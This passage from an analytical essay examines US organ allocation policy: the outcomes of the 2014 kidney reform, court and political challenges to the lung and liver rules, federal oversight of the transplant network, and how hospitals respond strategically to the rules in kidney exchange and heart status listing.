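The figure of 8,380 counts all the years that recipients would live after a transplant, including years they would have lived on dialysis anyway. The proposal also gives the years gained over dialysis per transplant, and multiplying these by the number of transplants puts the real gain at about 2,100 a year (5.27 × 11,365 − 5.01 × 11,531). In 2008, the committee had publicized the gain over dialysis, about 3,400. Anyone comparing 8,380 with 3,400 would have thought that the compromise saved far more life than the 2008 version, but it saved less on either measure.

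### What happened after 2014

Stewart, Wilk and Klassen (2019), in *KAS Turns Four*, followed the results for almost four years. These are shares of all transplants from deceased donors:

| | Before | Soon after | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American patients | 32% | nearly 40% | 34% |
| Patients who can't use 99–100% of donors | 2% | 17% | 9% |
| Patients with ten or more years on dialysis | 4% | over 15% | 5% |
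| Patients aged 65 and over | 23% | 18% | almost 23% |
| Kidneys used outside the donor's local area | 20% | 33% | 30% |

The early surges happened because the new rules moved a backlog of long-waiting and hard-to-match patients to the front. The committee had expected this. Once the backlog cleared, African Americans made up 32% of the list and received 34% of transplants. Patients who were almost impossible to match made up about 7% of the list and received 9% of transplants.

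In *Transition probabilities between changing sensitization levels, waitlist activity status*, other researchers found a similar change. Before 2014, White candidates were more likely to get a transplant than Black or Hispanic candidates with similar antibody levels. Afterwards they had no significant advantage, except possibly among the hardest to match. Official OPTN/SRTR data show transplant rates rising in every age and racial group between 2014 and 2019. But two years into the new system, Mark Aeder, who had worked on the proposal, told Transplant Living that patients of Asian heritage still had a noticeable gap between joining the list and getting a transplant.

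Older patients did better than many had feared. Their share of transplants recovered, and the total number of transplants rose by more than 25%, mostly for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as an increase in donors who had died of drug overdoses. But older patients received fewer of the best kidneys. Transplants of kidneys from roughly the top third in quality to people over 65 fell from 6% of all transplants to 3%, as the committee had intended.

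The forecasts were right about which groups would gain, but wrong about logistics. The 2012 proposal predicted a "minimal increase" in shipping kidneys between areas, but the share of kidneys shipped rose by half. It also predicted that hospitals would discard fewer kidneys, but the discard rate stayed at 18–20% and has since climbed to nearly 30%.

Nobody yet knows whether the new rules added the promised years of life. The share of transplanted kidneys still working after a year fell from 94.1% to 93.6%, which could be due to chance or to the early surge of high-risk patients. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* compared 20,345 recipients from before the change with 4,605 from after it, and suggested that middle-aged recipients may have accounted for a disproportionate share of additional deaths. The post-change group also included the surge,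 so the comparison is weak evidence about the system's long-term effects.

The argument about age has also continued. *Fixing a Mismatch*, published in 2025, argues again for age matching, partly because older patients turn down older kidneys and then compete with younger patients for better ones. The issue affects more people than it used to. Candidates aged 55 and over rose from 33% of the waiting list in 1999 to 55% in 2021, according to *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*.

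### What openness contributed and what it cost

Robinson traces the field's habit of consulting outsiders to Seattle in the early 1960s, when a hospital had far more patients than dialysis machines. Doctors decided who was medically eligible, and seven local laypeople chose among them. The committee favoured male breadwinners with children, and later reports suggested that it also favoured White applicants, according to extracts in Market Designer's *Crowdsourcing organ transplant ethics* (2022). Robinson admires the committee's honesty about making a moral choice, but its decisions are also a warning that lay judges bring their own prejudices. The kidney debate had an advantage over the committee because participants argued about published rules instead of choosing individual patients.

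He credits participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. Participation made the most difference while the committee was still choosing between designs. By the final round, Friedewald's slides showed just 16 comments on the survival score, and the committee left it unchanged. Commenters did win smaller changes. For example, hospitals now need a patient's special consent only for the lowest-quality kidneys.

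The simulations gave everyone the same numbers to argue about. Without them, older patients would have struggled to prove how much they stood to lose from LYFT. The people who ran the simulations still decided which results to put first, such as the figure of 8,380 life-years. Robinson acknowledges a related problem with transparency, that experts gain power when they translate technical rules into plain language.

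Simplified explanations of the rules can also mislead patients. James Myers (2014), in *Do the New UNOS Kidney Allocation Standards Discriminate*, describes how his surgeon drew four boxes for donors of different ages, crossed out the youngest group and told him he would no longer be eligible for their kidneys. In fact, the rules only put him further back in the queue for the best kidneys, and they judge kidneys on more than the donor's age. Myers first heard of the new system in this conversation, after a decade of public debate.

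Before the launch, the committee committed to audits, listing eight questions to answer after six months, after a year and then annually. Robinson stresses that the Scientific Registry is separate from the organisation that runs the matching. Stewart and his co-authors worked for the organisation that runs the matching, but they reported that discards hadn't fallen and that transplant rates varied 17-fold between local areas. The network later removed those areas' boundaries from the rules, an issue that also reached the courts. OPTN's *Eliminate Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation* (2023) reports that transplant rates then rose by 29% overall and 38% for Black candidates.

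The committee had left geography out of the 2014 reform. Sommer Gentry, a mathematician who studies organ allocation, pointed out in a presentation that the debate still took ten years. Robinson thinks that careful work on an algorithm can narrow people's attention and lead them to neglect other issues, as with geography here.

If the forecast was right, patients lost about 2,100 years of life for each year of delay. The 2008 document already included counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, a sliding scale for antibodies and a way for type B patients to receive some type A kidneys. These changes were much less controversial than the use of age, but most patients waited six more years for them because they were all in the same package. The network could probably have adopted at least the dialysis change sooner, because three local areas had been testing it since 2006.

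Reviewers have mostly drawn lessons about institutions from the book. DemocracySpot's review, *Voices in the Code* (2022), praises it for showing that a national process can work better than local ones, contrary to what many advocates of participation assume. The former patchwork of local exceptions, some more than 20 years old, supports this. However, the 17-fold gap between areas shows that a national process can also leave local inequalities in place. *Participatory Engineering of Algorithmic Social Technologies* (Venkatachalapathy, 2025) calls for participatory organisations that can keep adapting, which is a more demanding goal than one good consultation.

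### Who wrote the rules

Weimer and Wilk (2019), in *Allocation of Indivisible Life-Saving Goods With Both Intrinsic and Relational Quality*, see the kidney reform as showing that rulemaking by stakeholders can combine evidence with values. A sceptic could reply that the professionals were in charge throughout. The 2012 proposal's acknowledgements list about 110 people who served on the committees, more than two-thirds of them with medical degrees. Committee members chose which designs to simulate and which objections to accept. Patient groups attended the St Louis forum, but so did the professional societies of surgeons, physicians, laboratory specialists and transplant coordinators.

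Professionals drafted the rules, as the sceptic says, but they didn't simply get their way. The committee started with a plan that many doctors liked and ended with one that gave up most of the first plan's benefit. Older patients, who had the most to lose, kept about half of all transplants. This is good evidence that outside objections influenced the final rules.

The debate is weaker evidence that patients had as much influence as hospitals or the government. Patients got dialysis time added to LYFT, hospitals helped end LYFT, and federal officials stopped age matching. A survey might not have given patients more influence, since hospital staff also dominated the network's 2022 kidney exercise. The process makes it reasonable to ask people to accept the rules as a fair compromise, but it doesn't show that the public would have chosen them.

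### Patients who never reached the list

The rules can only help people a hospital has agreed to list. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* followed 439,455 Black and White adults who started dialysis between 2015 and 2019. Over a median follow-up of one year, about 21% of each group joined the list, and many of the others were probably too ill for a transplant. But after adjusting for other differences between the groups, the researchers found Black patients were 14% less likely to be listed.

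Robinson counts this among the system's main failings. Regulators can close hospitals whose transplants fail too often, which gives surgeons a reason to avoid patients who live far away or have nobody to look after them at home. He heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world."

People who had never been put on the waiting list, or even referred, were unlikely to attend a forum on how to rank it. They had some advocates, including the network's Minority Affairs Committee, which strongly supported counting time on dialysis before listing because this benefits people who join late. The audit plan also included checking whether hospitals started adding patients at a different rate. But the simulations covered only people who were already on the list or joined it, so they couldn't show how any design would affect everyone else. Under the new rules, someone who spends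 eight years on dialysis without a referral earns eight points but can't use them until a hospital puts them on the list.

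## Lawsuits and political challenges to allocation rules

Patients on the waiting list, and the hospitals that treat them, can challenge allocation rules outside the committees that write them. Anyone may send the US health secretary a formal "critical comment" about the OPTN's work, which the secretary must consider, and people who stand to lose under a policy may sue. Since 2013, challengers have used these routes to contest an age limit for adult lungs and the geographic boundaries that decided who got the first offer of a lung or liver.

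### A ten-year-old and the under-12 rule

In June 2013, ten-year-old Sarah Murnaghan was in intensive care in Philadelphia with cystic fibrosis, waiting for new lungs. Few lungs come from child donors, and the rules offered adult donors' lungs to adults and adolescents before any child under 12, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). The lung allocation score then covered only adolescents and adults, while younger children had two priority levels.

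Her parents appealed to the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius. She ordered a review of the policy but made no exception for Sarah, pointing out that 40 adults in Pennsylvania were also waiting and that other children in the same hospital might die too, as ABC News' *Federal Judge Rules for Dying Girl Needing Lung Transplant* (2013) reported. The family then sued, arguing that the rule broke the National Organ Transplant Act, which requires allocation to be equitable and to address children's particular needs. On 5 June, Judge Michael Baylson ordered Sebelius to suspend the rule for Sarah. To get her onto the adult list, the network had to create a second record with a false date of birth, according to Good Morning America.

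Baylson's order was temporary, and he noted that the network would soon meet to consider suspending the rule (Courthouse News). On 10 June, the network's executive committee kept the rule but let doctors ask a national review board to consider a particular child alongside adults. Sarah received lungs two days later. They failed, but she survived after a second transplant.

Sebelius's objection is hard to answer. The judge was hearing one patient's case, and whoever would otherwise have received those lungs was not represented. The network's exception was fairer because any child under 12 could benefit from it, though only if a doctor applied.

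The 2023 lung score abolished the separate queues, but children under 12 still got a fixed 1.91 or 0.44 points for urgency, while adolescents could get up to 25. When people objected during public comment, the lung committee looked at sample match runs. It found infants and adolescents mixed together near the top, as Miller and Alcorn report, and left the scores unchanged.

### How lungs lost their local boundaries

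For years, the network generally offered lungs and livers first to the sickest patients within the donor's "donation service area", according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The 58 areas were irregular in shape and size, and each belonged to one organ procurement organization.

In November 2017, a lung patient in New York sued the health department (HHS) over the boundaries used to allocate lungs. The network conceded that its lung policy relied too heavily on them. On 24 November it made an emergency change, replacing the local area with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. The wider zones, at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 nautical miles, stayed the same. Lease, the lung committee's chair, says in the presentation *Changes in Lung Allocation* that the change distributed lungs more broadly, but also lists higher travel costs and more inefficiency for transplant programmes.

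Lawyers for liver patients noticed that the lawsuit had achieved within days what the ordinary process had not, even though no court had ruled that the boundaries were illegal.

### The fight over livers

On 1 December 2017, a week after the lung change, the lawyer Motty Shulman wrote to the acting health secretary on behalf of a 25-year-old liver patient in New York. He asked for liver allocation rules based on medical criteria instead of "arbitrary geographic limitations". Shulman also represented a New York hospital association.

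Under the existing rules, a liver was offered first to the sickest suitable patient in the donor's local area, then in the wider region and finally in the rest of the country, as The Markup's *How a Group of Health Executives Transformed the Liver Transplant System* (2023) explains. In *Callahan v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit gave the example of a liver from Charleston, South Carolina, that would go to a moderately ill patient in Memphis, 600 miles away, ahead of a critically ill patient in Atlanta, which is 266 miles away and on the flight path.

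In 2012, the network's board had called the geographic disparities unacceptably high. Three days after Shulman's letter, it approved a compromise that added a 150-mile circle for very ill patients but kept the old areas and regions. Shulman filed a critical comment in May 2018 and a lawsuit in July. Two weeks later, HHS told the network that it "has not justified and cannot justify" using the areas and regions, and gave it until December to adopt a policy without them.

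The liver committee considered two replacements, both based on circles of 150, 250 and 500 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. The "acuity circles" version puts urgency first. Patients with a liver score of 37 or more, on a scale from 6 to 40, get offers throughout the 500-mile circle before anyone with a lower score, even a patient in the donor's own hospital. The alternative gave more weight to how close the patient was to the donor.

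Public comment lasted about three weeks. The timeline in *Callahan v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2020) shows that the committee could make little use of the comments. Staff circulated a spreadsheet of 1,200 comments at 11:10 p.m. on 1 November, in a format the court agreed was "virtually unreadable", and the committee met at 8:30 the next morning. Seventeen comments from major institutions never reached its members. They voted 11 to 9 for the version that favoured nearby patients. A month later the board chose acuity circles instead, expecting fewer deaths on the waiting list and more equal access. Its executive director had warned members that adopting neither option would carry "tremendous organizational risk".

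Modelling predicted that wider sharing would cause hospitals in parts of the South and Midwest to lose livers and areas such as New York State to gain them. The regions expected to lose livers had more rural poverty and more people with poor insurance, and their hospitals argued that the change would deepen socioeconomic inequality. Supporters of wider sharing appealed to equity too, arguing that equally sick patients on either side of a boundary should be treated equally. The two sides also disagreed about whether doctors in places like New York used exceptions more freely to raise their patients' scores. If so, some of the apparent difference in urgency between regions came from doctors' habits.

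### What the courts decided

Four patients and fourteen hospitals sued HHS and UNOS in April 2019 over a new organ allocation policy. They claimed that HHS had skipped required steps, that the policy and its adoption were arbitrary, and that the defendants had denied them due process. The policy took effect on 14 May. The next day, Judge Amy Totenberg suspended it while the plaintiffs appealed (JD Supra), and the old rules returned.

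The appeal concerned a regulation requiring the secretary to refer "significant proposed policies" to an advisory committee and publish them for comment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. HHS had done neither. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in September 2019 that this duty covers only policies the board recommends making legally enforceable and other matters the secretary specifies. The network had never asked the secretary to make an allocation policy enforceable, because hospitals complied voluntarily. Because they were formally optional, national rules on who gets a liver could take effect without the extra scrutiny, even though hospitals had no other national system to use.

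The case went back to Totenberg, who refused in January 2020 to block the policy. She wrote that her role was "not to determine which policy is best". She found that officials had met the legal test, which required them to consider the relevant evidence and give a rational explanation, but she criticised the disruption they had caused.

Her ruling also exposed a gap in accountability. The decision she could review was HHS's, but the agency admitted that it had made no formal findings of its own and had deferred to the network. UNOS had done the work but denied being a federal agency. Totenberg said that internal UNOS messages obtained by the plaintiffs contained "arguable evidence of bias", but she left them out of the record for reviewing the policy because nothing showed that HHS knew about them. An appeals court later upheld a decision to make such messages public, according to the law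 firm Crowell & Moring. UNOS also denies responsibility in the class action over race in kidney tests, arguing that the network's policy was "silent" on how to calculate kidney function (Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*).

The acuity circles policy began in February 2020, just before the pandemic, so its effects are hard to isolate. The network's own monitoring found that the most urgent patients got transplants at a higher rate and that areas differed less in how ill patients had to be to get one. Livers also travelled about twice as far. In 2023, journalists at The Markup and The Washington Post reported that transplants had fallen in several Southern and Midwestern states and risen in New York and California. Both sides had therefore been broadly right about the policy's effects. They disagreed about whether reducing disparities between patients on the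 waiting list justified taking livers from places where fewer sick people get onto the list.

### What counts as a permissible reason

The liver case depended heavily on the federal clause that bars allocation "based on" where a candidate lives or is listed, except as far as other criteria require. The hospitals argued that "based on" meant "mainly based on", so boundaries could remain as a secondary factor. Totenberg called this reading implausible. She accepted that any system must consider geography unless it sends every organ to the neediest patient in the country. But the network must tie its use of distance to a goal the regulation recognises, for example by showing that long journeys waste organs.

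Totenberg thought that on this reading, local boundaries could be lawful if they were the best way to place organs efficiently, and she worried about the breadth of HHS's "cannot justify". She upheld HHS's decision partly because the network had defended the boundaries so weakly. The network's own general counsel had told federal officials that the boundaries were "arbitrary and capricious", the legal phrase for a decision that courts should strike down. In its letter, HHS also condemned the boundaries for every other organ, so the dispute over livers affected kidney patients too.

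Allocation rules treat age differently for patients under 18 than for adults. Congress told the transplant network to address children's needs, and the lung committee relied on that instruction when it gave children 20 points. To favour younger adults over older ones, the committee would have had to tie age to clinical criteria, as in the kidney debate. It left that for a future revision.

The Act requires "established medical criteria", so the committee had to justify priority for people who had donated an organ while alive on medical grounds. Miller and Alcorn reason that every living donor was a medical patient who had surgery. By contrast, the network can't give priority for donating money to transplant research, signing up as a donor or having a relative who donated after death. Miller and Alcorn also repeat the argument that living donors add to the supply of organs, and say that some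 transplant professionals find the promise of priority useful when they talk to potential donors.

The surgery argument is not enough to justify priority for living donors. Someone who has had a knee replaced was also a medical patient, and nobody thinks this should affect their place in a queue for lungs. Living donors are different because they gave up an organ and took a risk for someone else, which is a moral reason. The ethics committee was more direct about this and spoke of making donors whole. The argument about supply is stronger, but it could also justify rewarding people who register as donors, as Israel does by giving them priority.

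Drawing the line at surgery still has practical justifications. Hospital records can prove that someone donated a kidney, and few people would donate one just to gain priority for a lung. Priority for financial gifts would favour the rich and come close to selling organs, which federal law forbids. The legal category therefore produces a defensible result but obscures the reason for it. A survey could ask people whether past donors deserve priority, but even if respondents clearly said yes, the network would have to restate that view as a medical criterion before acting on it.

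### A new board under closer federal control

Mintz (2026) reports that a 2022 Senate investigation found that the network's operational failures had contributed to patients' deaths. Congress responded with the 2023 law that ended UNOS's monopoly and separated the board from the contractor. The American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit that now supports the board, ran a national election for 35 new members, according to its *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System to Improve Outcomes*.

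The board still approves allocation policy, and CVP, a contractor that works closely with HRSA, now supports the committees that draft it. But HRSA has gained more ways to influence which policies reach the board and what happens to them afterwards. It now collects hospitals' registration fees as well as approving them, and the fees rose to $1,268 per patient in October 2026 (HRSA's *August 2026 update* (2026)). Federal rules also require full funding to be available before a project starts, so the budget affects which policies go ahead and when. HRSA can also pause the network's work, as it did with new composite scores because organs were being offered out of order.

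According to HRSA's *July 2026 update* (2026), the agency plans a regulation that would let the health secretary directly enforce certain critical network policies for the first time. It is unclear from the update whether these include allocation rules. Under the existing regulation, hospitals that break an enforceable policy risk losing access to Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes.

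It is less clear that patients have gained influence. Eight board members representing patients and donors resigned during the reforms, which the American Society of Transplantation saw as a sign that HRSA was neglecting the community's expertise (AST). The law protects these seats. When a transplant recipient on the board died in early 2026, the board had too few patient and donor representatives to hold formal votes at its March meeting (OPTN (2026)). At a special meeting on 3 April, the board extended its president's and vice president's terms by a year. That spring and summer, two national town halls replaced the usual regional meetings (HRSA).

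### Self-government or political control

One argument for leaving allocation to the transplant community is that its committee members know how long a liver keeps and which forecasts to distrust. They can compare a policy's effects on everyone waiting, whereas judges and politicians tend to hear from one patient at a time. Hospitals may also be more willing to follow rules they helped to write, and the Eleventh Circuit called voluntary compliance "excellent". Judge Totenberg thought Congress wanted the network to make this kind of judgement. When HHS hurried the network, 1,200 people and institutions commented on a policy, but its drafters had no time to read the comments.

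But medical training doesn't tell anyone how to choose between a patient in Atlanta and one in New York, and many of those voting worked for hospitals that stood to gain or lose. The network had recognised the liver problem in 2012 but still hadn't put a solution into effect six years later. HHS observed in its 2018 letter that consensus might be impossible and that the law didn't require it. A health secretary answers to an elected president and to Congress, and courts can review the department's decisions. The hospitals' failed attempt to use UNOS's internal messages shows how much harder it is to hold a private body to account.

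Political control has its own bias, towards people who can attract attention. Sarah Murnaghan's family had national television coverage, and the New York liver patients had a hospital association's lawyer. Political control can also change direction quickly. The emergency action of 2017 sent lungs farther from where they were donated, and the one in 2026 was meant to keep them closer. The network took both actions before asking the public.

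The liver dispute supports a limited role for government. HHS was right to force a decision that the network had put off for years, and it had a legal basis for demanding better reasons for the boundaries. It had much less justification for a four-month deadline, since the old rules had been in place since 2013 and a few more weeks would have let the committee read the comments. If the secretary starts enforcing allocation policies, the public might get more time. The Eleventh Circuit's reading requires a significant policy that the board recommends for enforcement to go to the advisory committee and be published in the Federal Register for comment, unless the new regulation changes that too.

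## How hospitals and patients respond to the rules

Courts and health secretaries change allocation rules openly, but hospitals, procurement organizations and patients can also change a rule's effects without changing its text, because they supply many of the facts it depends on. Hospitals choose which patient-donor pairs to enter in a kidney exchange and which device to use on a failing heart, and patients choose where to register. When priority depends on one of these choices, hospitals and patients have a reason to choose differently.

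### Why a hospital might hold pairs back

Suppose hospital A has two incompatible pairs, a1 and a2, which can swap donors with each other. Pair b1, at another hospital, can swap with a2 but not with a1. If all three join a kidney exchange, it can arrange either swap but not both. Each swap yields two transplants, so the exchange needs a tie-break. If it uses a score like the one Freedman and colleagues built, and b1's patient is 30 while a1's is 70, it swaps a2 with b1, and A gets one transplant. A would have got two by keeping both pairs out of the exchange and swapping them itself.

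Now add another outside pair, b0, which can swap only with a1. If A joins, a1 swaps with b0 and a2 with b1, making four transplants. If A withholds its pairs, b0 and b1 have nobody to swap with, and there are only two transplants.

| Outside pairs in the pool | Transplants if A joins | Transplants if A withholds |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | 2 (one for A) | 2 (both for A) |
| b0 and b1 | 4 (two for A) | 2 (both for A) |

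When b0 is in the pool, A gains nothing by withholding. But a hospital may not know who else has joined. If b0 is in the pool with probability p, A can expect 1 + p transplants by joining and is sure of two by withholding. A hospital that cares only about its own patients will therefore withhold unless it is certain that b0 is in the pool. At p = 0.9, withholding gains the hospital 0.1 transplants on average, while patients as a whole lose 1.8.

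Withholding also prevents the tie-break from being applied, so the 70-year-old gets a kidney and the 30-year-old doesn't, whatever the survey respondents preferred. Freedman and colleagues couldn't observe this in their simulations, because pairs joined the simulated pool regardless of how the algorithm treated them.

An exchange could promise every hospital at least as many transplants as that hospital could arrange alone. Game theorists call a set of swaps that keeps this promise "individually rational", as *Opting Into Optimal Matchings* (2016) explains. In the first case above, the exchange would have to swap a1 with a2, which would override the tie-break but not reduce the total number of transplants. With three-way cycles, keeping the promise can reduce the total. If a1 could join a cycle with two outside pairs, three patients would get kidneys, but only one of them would be A's patient.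 The exchange would have to choose A's internal swap instead, which gives only two transplants.

The economists Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth showed in 2014 that making this promise can lose very many transplants in the worst case but loses few in almost every large pool, whereas making no promise can lose many. The US network's subcommittee rejected a similar guarantee because it would reduce the number of matches. If the subcommittee's estimate of that reduction came from re-running past pools, it left out any pairs that hospitals would have entered only with the guarantee.

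### What US hospitals did

In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019), Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues combined records of US kidney exchange transplants from 2008 to 2014 with data from the three largest national exchanges. They found that hospitals arranged 62% of the transplants internally, outside those exchanges.

Many of these internal swaps wasted scarce donors. An exchange that maximizes transplants will usually save type O kidneys for type O patients. In the largest exchange, the National Kidney Registry, 6.5% of type O donors gave to patients with other blood types. In hospitals' internal swaps the figure was 22.8%, and almost none of those recipients had antibodies that would have made them hard to match.

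The pairs that reached the registry were also hard to match. About 59% of their patients had type O blood, but only 32% of their donors did. One would expect this if hospitals matched their easy pairs first and sent the rest. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't test that directly because they had no record of the pairs each hospital had available.

Concern for their own patients explains only part of how hospitals behave. Small hospitals can arrange the fewest swaps internally, so they should have the most to gain from joining. Yet only about 30% of hospitals doing 50 kidney transplants a year took part in the registry, compared with about 80% of those doing 250. Cost is a likely reason, since the registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and joining meant extra tests and paperwork. These sums are tiny compared with the value of a transplant to patients and insurers, which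 the researchers put at over $1 million. But a hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 for the operation and has to cover its costs from that.

They estimate that fixing these problems would add 240 to 500 transplants a year to a total of about 800. Even the lower figure is much larger than the effects of the points schemes the US network tested for its own exchange.

### Crediting hospitals for what they contribute

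The proposed remedy is to reward hospitals for the transplants their pairs make possible. In a simplified model with a large pool and only blood types A and O, the number of transplants is

transplants = 2 × (A patients with O donors) + 1 × (pairs with matching blood types) + 0 × (O patients with A donors)

A pair with a type A patient and a type O donor adds two transplants, because it can swap donors with a pair whose type O patient would otherwise not get one. An additional pair with a type O patient and a type A donor adds none, because too many such pairs are already waiting for a partner.

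Exchanges have instead rewarded a hospital only with a chance of a match for its own patient. A hospital with two of the valuable pairs can swap them internally and be certain of two transplants. If it submits them, each has about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital can expect 1.6 transplants on average. But submitting them would add four transplants to the exchange under the simple model, or just under three under the more realistic model that Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the registry's data. If the hospital received credit for that contribution and could use it to get matches for its other patients, submitting the pairs would be the better choice.

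An earlier proposal gave hospitals credit for the number of pairs they submitted, whatever their type. According to *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019), its designers proved that hospitals could not gain by hiding pairs. But the proof assumes that each pair stays in the pool for only one period and that the exchange knows how many pairs each hospital usually has. Agarwal and colleagues don't expect better rewards to be enough, because in most of their calculations poor rewards account for less of the loss than fragmentation as a whole. They therefore also recommend subsidies or compulsory participation.

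Using credits to break ties would also leave fewer ties to be settled by public values. An exchange would reward a hospital by favoring its hard-to-match patients over those at other hospitals, which usually doesn't change the total number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues wanted survey-based scores to settle largely the same choices. With credits, two similar type O patients could have different prospects because one patient's hospital had contributed more useful pairs.

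### Ranking heart patients by their treatment

On 18 October 2018, the US network replaced its three priority levels for adult heart patients with six, called statuses. A patient's status depended heavily on their treatment. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart, could qualify for Status 2. Stable patients with a durable implanted pump, which can support the heart for years, generally went into Status 4.

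The idea was that sicker patients need more drastic treatment. But doctors choose the treatment, and they knew what each choice was worth. Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared 1,567 patients listed in the winter and spring after the change with 1,606 listed in the same months a year earlier. The shares of patients listed with each treatment changed as follows:

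| Basis for listing | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Exception request | +12 |
| Balloon pump | +4 |
| ECMO, a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs | +1.2 |
| High dose of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat | −3 |
| Low dose of such drugs | −18 |

The researchers also sorted the earlier patients into the new statuses to estimate the share of patients each status should have had. The actual share in Status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than expected, and the lower statuses had fewer patients than expected.

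The change was larger among people who received a heart. The share of them who had a balloon pump while waiting rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to research cited in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026). The rules probably explain part of the gap between the two measures, since patients with pumps moved up the list and got hearts sooner.

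### Was it gaming?

Anagnostides and colleagues call this the "device game" and describe it as rampant. The timing supports them, because it is hard to think of a medical reason why so many patients would need a different device just as the rules changed. The pumps also spread to patients for whom such devices generally do little. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* (2021) looked at such patients, who had stiff or thickened heart muscle or a heart defect from birth. Most joined the list in Status 4 but tended to be in Status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps.

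Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021) found in *Geographic Variation in Candidate Listing Behavior Under the New Heart Allocation Policy* that almost all hospitals used the high statuses more than expected. Hospitals were especially likely to do this in areas where high-priority patients had been getting hearts at a high rate under the old rules.

Doctors can reasonably reply that the statuses are crude, and that someone who has examined a patient may see a danger the criteria miss. Using a pump to raise that patient's status then corrects a mistake in the rules. This argument is plausible for patients with stiff hearts, who had poor options under a system built around devices that didn't suit them. Doctors may also have clinical reasons for choosing a pump. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a 2024 review, notes that doctors can insert a balloon pump through an artery near the shoulder, which lets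 patients walk and exercise while they wait.

Results after the change were also good, but they don't rule out gaming. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (2026) reports that among high-priority patients who weren't on ECMO, average waiting time fell from 71 days to 19 and deaths on the waiting list fell from 19% to 7%, while three-year survival after a transplant stayed about the same. People who wait 19 days have less time to die on the list than people who wait 71, and moving healthier patients into a high-priority group lowers its death rate even if nobody's health improves.

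Little of this evidence shows that doctors lied, which the word "gaming" implies. A doctor can sincerely believe that a pump is reasonable and still be more inclined to use one because it gets the patient a heart sooner. The patient may well benefit. The people harmed are those lower on the list whose doctors were more restrained, and patients who suffer bleeding or poor blood flow to other organs from a pump they didn't strictly need.

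Evidence from liver transplants makes it harder to attribute such changes to medical judgement alone. Until March 2002, being in intensive care could raise a US liver patient's priority. The network then switched to a score based on blood tests, and intensive care no longer counted. The economist Jason Snyder found in 2010 that hospitals used intensive care less after the change, and that use fell most in areas where several transplant hospitals competed for the same livers. If hospitals had put patients in intensive care only because of medical need, a new ranking formula shouldn't have reduced its use, or reduced it more where hospitals competed.

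### Exceptions that became routine

To get an exception, a doctor argues that a patient is as urgent as others in a higher status. According to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (2025), one aim of the 2018 heart rules was to reduce exceptions by giving doctors more statuses to choose from. But Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* that 38.6% of the 26,300 candidates between October 2018 and September 2024 used exceptions.

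Regional boards review the requests. Since October 2018, each board has judged cases from other regions, according to UNOS (2019), which should reduce the temptation to favour local colleagues or block local rivals. But boards still refuse fewer than 5% of requests, and a refusal can come too late to matter, because patients move up as soon as the hospital applies. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (2026) found that 26.1% of 11,508 patients with exception requests had a heart transplant before the board had received the paperwork, including 174 whose requests the board later denied.

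Fatma and colleagues compared patients given exceptions with those who met the standard criteria, using a score of up to 50 that rises with the predicted risk of death without a transplant. In Status 1, 33% of patients with exceptions scored below 40, compared with 2% of those who met the standard criteria. In Status 2, the figures were 41% and 19%. The score is only moderately good at ranking these very ill patients by risk, but it did about as well for patients with exceptions as for the others.

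The same study gives reasons not to abolish exceptions. Most patients who used them to reach the top two statuses did score above 40. In Statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions were generally sicker than those without. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) found that patients with exceptions in the top two statuses died less often than other patients in those statuses, but much more often than patients in lower statuses. Given that there are only six statuses, the patients with exceptions were roughly in the right place.

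Some doctors may also be using urgency to compensate for the difficulty of finding a match. Exceptions are more common among type O patients, who wait longer because fewer hearts suit them. Fatma and colleagues suggest giving these patients separate points in a composite score, so that nobody has to present a matching problem as an emergency. They also suggest showing review boards the risk score. Inserting a balloon pump wouldn't directly raise that score, though using some more drastic devices would.

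### Rewards for donors and second registrations

Some rules are meant to change behaviour. A law Israel passed in 2008 gives priority to people who registered as organ donors before they needed an organ, and to close relatives of people who donated. Its supporters hoped more people would register if doing so might one day help them.

Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth tested the idea in a laboratory game in which participants played for money and decided whether to "donate" at a cost to themselves. Giving donors priority raised donations significantly. But Israel's donor card let people make their donation depend on a clergyman's approval after their death, so someone who expected a refusal could get priority without expecting to donate. When Kessler and Roth added a similar loophole to the game, in a 2014 study, most players used it and the gain disappeared. Once players could see how many others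 were using it, donations fell below the level with no priority rule.

The damage seems to have been smaller in Israel. Avraham Stoler and colleagues found that families agreed to donation in 45% of cases from 1998 to 2010 and in 55% from 2011 to 2015, after a publicity campaign about the law. The campaign may have changed minds for other reasons, and a comparison over time can't separate its effect from the law's. Still, the loophole evidently didn't produce the collapse seen in the laboratory, where it was easy to use and everyone could see it being used.

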